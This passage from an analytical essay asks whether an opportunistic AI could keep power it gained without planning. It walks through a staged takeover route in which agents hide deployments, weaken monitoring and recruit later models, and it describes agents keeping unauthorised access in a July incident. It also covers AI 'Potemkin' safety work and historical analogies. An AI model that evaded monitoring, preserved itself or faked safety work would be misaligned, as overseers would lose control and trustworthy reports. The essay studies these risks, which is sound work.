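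But if an AI's aims become longer-term, it has a plan by the time it is keeping power, as Carlsmith expected. Planning that develops late could explain how a takeover that starts opportunistically comes to last, but not how a takeover could happen without any planning. The planning would also have to develop while the AI still had power to keep. If one piece of unauthorised access lasts two weeks and ambitious aims arise about once a year, the chance that they arise in time to use it is only about 4%. Developers would still have a serious problem, because no test before deployment can detect a plan that does not exist yet.

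### How people might do the consolidating

During the blackout, the company did more to keep the system in power, by ordering diesel, than the system did itself. People also do much of the work in Cotra's account of how agents like those of July 2026 could end up taking over. Platformer quotes her as saying that the route would go through "first taking over the AI company itself".

| Stage of Cotra's route | Who does the work | Foresight the agents need |
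|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company | Agents | Some, to predict where people will look |
| They weaken the company's security and monitoring | Agents | Little, if monitoring gets in the way of today's task |
| The company keeps supplying computing power and builds better models | People | None |
| Agents bring the new models into the group and try to align them with its interests | Agents | A lot |
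| The company hands over more of its operations and research | Mainly people | Little |
| Governments and armed forces come to depend on the systems | Mainly people | Little |
| Agents seize hard power | Agents | Depends on how much resistance is left |

The fourth stage is the hardest to reconcile with the strong version of the opportunist claim, in which the system has no distant aim. An agent that wants to finish today's task gains nothing from the loyalty of a model released months later. A scenario described by Sotala has a similar problem. Google follows an AI strategist's advice and grows too powerful for society to stop, so people do most of the work of consolidating power. But the AI also writes obscure code that detects and sabotages other AI projects, which requires it to treat projects that are still harmless as future threats.

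A new model might not need persuading, however. If the company trains it the same way as the old one, it may have the same kind of short-term aims and use whatever access earlier agents left behind, as agents did on 19 July. AI systems as a group might then keep power even though no single system would keep it for long. This would last only while each new model has more to gain from using that access than from reporting it. Two reward-seeking systems have similar aims, but each seeks its own reward, so a company could turn them against each other by rewarding reports highly enough.

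People might also lose the ability to correct their AI systems even if no system planned for that to happen. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers, which are AIs motivated mainly by scoring well, to put effort only into work that someone might check. Research that makes AI more capable is fairly easy to check, because developers can test whether performance improves. Safety research is much harder to judge. A company that gave both jobs to fitness-seekers could get real progress in capability but only the appearance of progress in safety, which Redwood Research calls "Potemkin work".

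This is probably the best support for step 5. Each report only has to look good on the day somebody reads it, but a company that relies on a thousand such reports may no longer know whether its safeguards work. Its chance of regaining control then shrinks each month as a side effect of ordinary work. Weak safety research would do less damage if people did the essential work themselves and used the AI systems for tasks they could check.

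A critic can reply that people support these systems only while they seem safe and useful. The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI responded to the July attack by expanding its monitoring of internal agents, improving its security and slowing its research. OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called Astra, which it thought might have "critical" hacking abilities, and paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. OpenAI could not have done this if it were helplessly dependent on its systems.

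However, OpenAI only slowed its work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company still planned to release Astra, but that it would take longer to do so safely. The third stage of Cotra's route requires only that people keep supplying computing power and building better models, which they can do under stricter rules. The critic's reply therefore depends on whether monitoring improves faster than the agents' ability to evade it. The outcome also comes closer to gradual disempowerment as people do more of the work.

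### Which threats allow a late response

An opportunist could also deal with each threat as it arises, the same way it gained power. Whether this works depends on how late a response can start and still succeed. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Threat | Possible response | Latest time to start |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody revokes a password | Use another one | After it happens |
| An engineer is about to shut down a server | Move the work to another machine | Minutes before |
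| The diesel is running out | Order more | 36 hours before |
| Chips are wearing out | Buy or make new ones | Months before |
| A new model with other aims is on its way | Influence its training | Before training ends |
| A rival is gaining strength | Weaken it or make a deal | While the rival is still weaker |
| People secretly plan to switch everything off at once | Hide copies elsewhere | Before they act |

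A system that cares only about the next day can handle the first two threats but not the others. The July agents fit this pattern, since they set up programs that would restart after deletion but did little about what people might try next. Greater speed would help, because a system that could seize a new data centre within an hour would not need fuel for the old one. Speed would not help with chips unless the system could also make the factories faster.

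Good habits can partly replace foresight. A rule to order diesel whenever the tank falls below 80% would have saved the system in the blackout, because the delivery would have arrived a few hours before the fuel ran out. The system could have followed this rule without thinking about the day after tomorrow. Companies that train AI systems to run data centres have good reason to teach them such habits, so an opportunist may be better at routine maintenance than one would expect from its aims.

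But habits protect a system only against the kinds of trouble they fit, and people can look for other kinds. Once the engineers realised the system ignored anything more than a day away, they could book an electrician to disconnect the building next month and announce the date. The system would do nothing until the last day, by which time they could have moved every important service elsewhere. Patient people can exploit this short-sightedness repeatedly.

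People can also combine their measures. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of blocking each attempt to regain control, and one success is enough. If people try five independent measures at once, the system has a 59% chance of keeping control, and if they try twenty, it has only a 12% chance. Unlike a planner, an opportunist wouldn't try to stop people from organising such an effort before it began.

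Rival AI systems might be less of a threat to an opportunistic AI than they seem. Discussing the earlier story, Christiano said that its AI systems were not all on the same team and competed constantly in ordinary ways, such as marketing rival burger chains. Many of them would still prefer that people be deluded about what is happening, and might bring that about without an explicit agreement. A reader asked why a security AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the others. Christiano answered that if people could understand the evidence, they would train some systems to explain the risks to them. An opportunist can therefore rely on its rivals' silence only if events have become too complicated for people to follow.

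### Catastrophe without lasting power

A system might do enormous harm before anyone took its power away. Sotala's concept of a major strategic advantage covers such cases, because a system can have one without having the power to rule. It would need only what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It could be poor at other things, presumably including long-range planning. How much skill it needed would depend on the strength of the world's defences.

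An AI system that holds power briefly can cause a global catastrophe only if it controls something very dangerous. Sotala points out that people can already cause such harm with ordinary human intelligence, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. An AI system with that authority might need to hold it for only an hour. The system in the blackout is much less dangerous. Taking over a hospital's servers could kill people, but if each such incident killed 100, it would take 100,000 incidents to reach Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths.

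It is also unclear why a system with short-term aims would deliberately cause a catastrophe. Sotala's desperate AIs do so because they expect rivals to defeat their long-term goals. An opportunist would be more likely to cause one as a side effect, for example by disabling a safety system that slowed it down. That is a serious risk, but it would not be a takeover if people regained control afterwards. Critics of step 5 could therefore be right about consolidation even if everything Sotala says about catastrophes is true.

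A catastrophe could make it easier for a later system to keep power. If it reduced people's chance of regaining control from 10% a month to 1%, a system that seized power afterwards would have an 89% chance of keeping it for a year, instead of 28%. The system would still lose power eventually if the monthly chance stayed at 1%. For it to keep power indefinitely, the damage would have to permanently prevent people from recovering, or give the system time to acquire longer-term aims.

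### What remains of the objection

A system with a distant aim but no plan, as in the weak version of the claim, has good reason to buy diesel and spare chips and to keep hidden copies of itself. But if it takes these steps because they lead towards that aim, it has begun to plan. It could avoid planning by following a general policy, like the burglar who tries every door. Its rules might be to keep a reserve of everything and to remove anyone's ability to switch it off.

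Such rules would deal with fuel and chips, and perhaps with some attempts to correct the system. They would work less well against people who had studied the rules, or against a new model whose training the system had to influence in a specific way at a specific time. A system capable enough to take over would probably notice this and make a plan. The weak version therefore remains plausible as an account of how a takeover begins, but the objection makes it unlikely that the takeover would stay unplanned to the end.

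The objection is more serious for the strong version. A system that cares only about the next day will not spend effort on protecting itself from threats next month, however capable it is. People who understand the threat and can still organise should be able to remove it, unless it can do something irreversible within a day. Without such an act, its power lasts only if people become less able to remove it for some other reason. They might come to depend on the system, lose the ability to check its work, or suffer an unrecoverable disaster. Similar models might also keep inheriting its position.

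People can address most of these conditions without knowing how far ahead an AI system looks. The company in the blackout could let emergency authority expire after a week, keep a manual switch, and practise running its payroll without the system. A system that planned ahead would try to undermine these precautions long before anyone used them, but one that cared only about the next day would leave them alone until it was too late to undermine them.

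## How far planning explains three historical rises to power

Historians disagree about how far Cosimo de' Medici, the English East India Company and Adolf Hitler planned their rises to power. Each gained power partly by taking advantage of opportunities, and each then had to keep it. The three cases are therefore a rough test of the objection that keeping power takes foresight even when gaining it does not.

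### Cosimo de' Medici in Florence

Fifteenth-century Florence was a republic dominated by about 200 families. Every two months, the city picked new leading officials by drawing names from bags of approved candidates. In 1433 a group of established families, usually called the oligarchs, exiled Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a rich banking family. A year later the draw happened to select enough Medici supporters to worry the oligarchs. Their leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his allies to bring troops to a square and seize the city hall. Only some came, and many of those left. Medici supporters rushed to defend the hall, although Cosimo was in Venice. Florence recalled him in triumph and exiled his enemies.

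*Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) describes Cosimo's style as "robust action", meaning moves that keep options open and commit to no visible goal. He rarely spoke in public and held office only briefly. When people begged him to act, he typically replied, "Yes my son, I shall look into that". Opponents could not predict him, and supporters who disagreed with one another could all believe he was on their side.

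The idea came partly from Eric Leifer's research on chess, which found that experts often try to keep several lines of play open, especially when the position is balanced. Healy (2003), in *Robust Action*, recalls Leifer's remark that game theory studies "games that do not have to be played". Healy thinks ambiguity is vital in real conflicts, where nobody can work out the result beforehand.

Padgett and Ansell's main evidence is a map of marriages, business dealings, loans and friendships among 92 leading families. The two factions were about equally rich, with median family wealth of roughly 21,000 florins on each side, but their connections were very different.

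| | Medici | Four leading oligarch families |
|---|---|---|
| Marriages within their own quarter of the city | 14% | 36% |
| Economic ties within their own quarter | 59% | 31% |
| Marriage ties of the families they married into (median) | 2 | 4.5 |

The Medici married into old families from other parts of Florence and did business with newer merchant families near home. These two groups despised each other and had few links except through the Medici. In a crisis, Medici supporters therefore had one family to follow, while each oligarch consulted many equals and heard conflicting advice.

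Padgett and Ansell argue that the oligarchs created most of this arrangement by accident, though it looks like a clever design. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the oligarchs refused to marry into families that had sympathised with the rebels, including the Medici, who had to look for spouses elsewhere in the city. Then wars with Milan and Lucca between 1424 and 1433 raised taxes to ruinous levels, and newer families looked for a patron to protect them. The Medici were the only leading family willing to help. On their account, Cosimo did not intend to take over the state "until the very end", when the alternative was exile.

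The family had even turned down a chance of power in 1393, when a crowd asked Vieri de' Medici to lead a revolt and he calmed them instead. Padgett and Ansell think this restraint saved the family from complete exclusion and eventually let it marry into both camps. Vieri can hardly have been preparing for 1434, even though such a refusal could be a sign of planning.

The network evidence explains why the Medici party held together better than it explains what Cosimo wanted. A secretive man with a plan could have arranged the same marriages and said as little about his aims as a man without one. Vespasiano, a Florentine who wrote about Cosimo, described a man who hid his aims. He recalled that when Cosimo wanted something, he made it look as if somebody else had started it. Cosimo also foresaw his exile and moved much of his wealth out of Florence beforehand.

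The data are also limited, because the 92 families include too many active partisans and the simplified map captures only about half of the recorded ties. Most of the information comes from Dale Kent's history of the Medici party. That history may record ties to the Medici more fully than ties among their followers, though Padgett and Ansell know of no such bias. *Network analysis, culture, and the problem of agency* more broadly criticizes some network research for neglecting what people believe and value. Padgett and Ansell do discuss beliefs about status, but they still have to infer Cosimo's intentions from his position.

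Historians of Florence have mostly ignored Padgett and Ansell's study. Wallnig (2025), in *Is There a Reception of Algorithm-Based Research in Traditional Historical Scholarship?*, found that John Najemy's history of Florence covers the crucial years without mentioning it, as do more specialised books. As a result, few of these historians have tested Padgett and Ansell's claim that nobody designed the party.

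Planning is much easier to see after 1434. The Medici manipulated the system for choosing officials and began using marriage as a tool of government. The secretary of Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo registered 14 elite marriages, 12 of which joined families from different quarters of Florence. The oligarchs had once forced the Medici to marry outside their own quarter, and the Medici now seem to have made this a policy for their supporters.

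Cosimo could also wait for a good time to act. According to a review of Najemy's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575*, Cosimo's power nearly collapsed between 1454 and 1458, when the city's councils refused to renew his electoral controls and dismissed a friend of his as chancellor. He approved a move to restore his position only after the death of Alfonso of Aragon, a foreign ruler who might have helped his opponents.

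Historians disagree about how complete this control was. Baker's *Review of The Medici* contrasts Nicolai Rubinstein, who stressed how far the family relied on the republic's laws, with Philip Jones, who thought such republics survived in name only. On either view, the Medici did a great deal of deliberate work to stay in power.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company was a London trading company with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the town and then joined a plot by local bankers and courtiers to replace the nawab. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, much of the nawab's army stood aside, and the Company put one of the plotters, Mir Jafar, on the throne. Clive received a personal gift of £234,000.

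The Company soon replaced Mir Jafar, quarrelled with his successor and won another war. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, home to roughly 20 million people. The taxes could pay for soldiers to protect that revenue, so each gain made others easier. The directors in London had not ordered this sequence. They often told their officials to avoid expensive wars, but letters took months to arrive.

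The historian J.R. Seeley made the best-known case that Britain acquired its empire by accident. In *The Expansion of England* (1883), he wrote that it seemed to have done so in "a fit of absence of mind", and he considered the conquest of India especially unintended. Fifty years earlier, the politician Thomas Macaulay had called it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders held imperial powers (quoted in Stern, *The Company-State*, 2011).

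Stern thinks it was less strange than it looked, because the Company had acted like a government long before Plassey. Peers (2012), reviewing the book, lists some of the evidence. By the late 1680s the Company was at war with both Siam and the nawab of Bengal. It minted coins, gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen, and decided who in the town could carry an umbrella. Stern argues that the real absence of mind came later, when the modern British state worked hard to forget where its empire had come from.

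This is strong evidence against the view that innocent merchants stumbled into politics. It is weaker evidence that anybody planned to rule Bengal, since a company can want authority over its own towns without wanting a province. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) suggests that the Company's ambitions grew with its power. The Company's records of 16,740 meetings between 1678 and 1795 show that, as it expanded through wars, it stopped treating its authority as a privilege from Crown and Parliament and began to claim that authority as a right. Some individuals did look ahead. In 1759, Clive wrote to the minister William Pitt that Bengal could be taken, but might be too much for a trading company to govern.

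Clive's doubt proved reasonable. Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, and estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million. The Company kept up its tax demands, and by 1771 it was collecting more than it had before the famine. Its shareholders meanwhile voted themselves higher dividends. When a London bank failed in June 1772 and credit became scarce across Europe, the Company could no longer pay its debts and had to ask the government for help.

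Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and council for Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. The British state stepped in partly because of the taxes the Company paid and the number of investors who would have suffered if it had failed. But the Company lost some of its independence in the rescue, and further laws took away more until the Crown replaced it as ruler in 1858.

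Britain kept Bengal, but the East India Company lost some control over its own affairs. The Company helped Britain keep the province by maintaining an army and reforming its administration. But it had also nearly ruined itself by taking what it could from Bengal during a famine, and the British government, which took a longer view, had to rescue it.

### Hitler and the Reichstag fire

Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933 because conservative politicians who expected to control him persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. On 27 February somebody set fire to the Reichstag, the parliament building, and police arrested a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside. The Nazis announced that a communist uprising had begun. The next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech and assembly and allowed the police to hold people without trial.

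In March, with the communist deputies in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers surrounding the chamber, parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The emergency decree stayed in force until 1945. Similarly, nobody withdrew the data centre's authority after the imaginary blackout.

Fritz Tobias argued from 1959 onwards that van der Lubbe set the Reichstag fire alone, and most historians have accepted this, though Benjamin Hett challenged it in *Burning the Reichstag* (2014). If Tobias was right, the Nazis neither set the fire nor foresaw it. They were still ready to exploit it. Hitler already wanted an enabling law, and Hermann Göring, who controlled the Prussian police, had enrolled thousands of stormtroopers as auxiliary police the week before.

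Hitler then dealt with some threats before they became urgent. His government banned all other parties by July 1933. In June 1934 he had the leaders of his own stormtroopers murdered, partly to reassure the army, whose support he would need when the elderly Hindenburg died. When Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over the president's powers, and the soldiers swore loyalty to him personally.

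Historians disagree most sharply about how far Hitler planned his foreign policy. A.J.P. Taylor, in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), argued that Hitler had no timetable for conquest and mostly exploited chances that others gave him. In 1938, for example, Austria's chancellor suddenly called a referendum on independence, and Hitler ordered an invasion for which his army had made little preparation. He seems to have decided on full annexation only after cheering crowds greeted him in Linz.

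Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler had described his programme years before he could carry it out. In *Mein Kampf*, published in the mid-1920s, Hitler argued that Germany should conquer land in the east, mainly from Russia, and he returned to this aim in his wartime conversations. Trevor-Roper also relied on Hermann Rauschning's record of talks with Hitler, which historians now regard as unreliable. His argument doesn't depend on that record, because Hitler repeated the aim in a second book, which he wrote in 1928 and never published.

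Both men could find support in the notes of a meeting in November 1937. Hitler told his military commanders that Germany must gain living space by force by 1943 to 1945 at the latest, and should move against Austria and Czechoslovakia earlier if, for example, a domestic crisis paralysed France. Taylor thought the meeting was mainly a manoeuvre in domestic politics, and pointed out that events did not follow Hitler's predictions. But a plan can leave its timing open, and Hitler knew what he wanted while he waited for chances to get it.

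Most later historians have taken roughly this position. Alan Bullock had once portrayed Hitler as largely an opportunist, but in a 1967 lecture he argued that Hitler combined consistent aims with opportunistic methods. Ian Kershaw later emphasised how officials "worked towards the Führer", guessing what Hitler would want and competing to provide it. Historians still disagree about how detailed Hitler's programme was and how firmly he controlled events, but few now deny that he had lasting aims in foreign policy.

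### Who looked ahead

| | Lasting aim before the main gain | Plan for the main gain | Foresight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medici | Family wealth and standing, perhaps not rule | Probably none until exile threatened | Mostly the Medici |
| East India Company | Profit, and authority over its settlements | For particular wars and plots, but probably not for ruling Bengal | The Company, and increasingly Parliament |
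| Hitler | Dictatorship and conquest in the east | A firm direction with improvised steps | Hitler and the officials who served him |

All three had a lasting aim. If Padgett and Ansell are right, the Medici had a distant aim but no plan, which fits the weak version of the opportunist claim. Hitler fits neither version well. He used opportunities very skillfully, but he knew roughly where he wanted them to lead, so he is closer to the planners who pick up useful things on the way.

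The closest match to the strong version, in which there is no distant aim either, is an East India Company official who wanted to make a fortune in Bengal and go home. He still thought years ahead, but he had little reason to care what happened to the province after he left. The power he helped win did not depend on his continued interest, because the Company still wanted it after he had gone.

The cases partly support the consolidation objection, because in each one somebody anticipated threats and gave something up to deal with them, whether by waiting for a foreign king to die or by lending £1.4 million to the failing East India Company. The Company's history also shows that one party can preserve gains that another made. But a government that kept an opportunistic AI system in place might also tighten its control over the system, as Parliament did over the Company, and then the AI would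 not have taken over.

### What three successes cannot show

All three cases are famous successes, so they are a poor guide to how often opportunism works. Suppose 1,000 groups improvise, each with a 1% chance of gaining power, and 50 groups plan carefully, each with a 10% chance. On average, ten improvisers and five planners will succeed. A historian who studied only the winners would find twice as many improvisers as planners, even though each planner was ten times as likely to succeed.

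Hindsight can also make events look planned when they weren't. The review *Arthur Field, The Intellectual Struggle for Florence* criticises Field for sometimes interpreting half a century of Florentine history in light of Cosimo's return. Historians can also miss a real plan, because people who plan to seize power have good reason not to write their plans down.

Another difference is that people usually care about their children, their reputations and their own old age, so even a person with no plan has reasons to protect a gain. The Medici arranged marriages whose benefits might come a generation later. An AI system whose only goal was a high score today would have no such reasons unless its goal changed.

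All three cases also involved institutions that retained knowledge over many years. The Company kept records of its meetings for over a century, and new officials inherited its forts, debts and treaties. Hitler took over a civil service and an army whose members already knew how to run a country. AI agents can also inherit things, such as the signing key they found in July 2026, but a leftover key is far less useful than a working government.

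Finally, none of these rulers gained irreversible power. The Florentines expelled the Medici in 1494 during a French invasion, the British Crown replaced the Company, and Allied armies destroyed Hitler's regime. A strong outside power played a large part in each case. Outside powers might well reverse a partial AI takeover too, but a worldwide one would leave no human power outside it.
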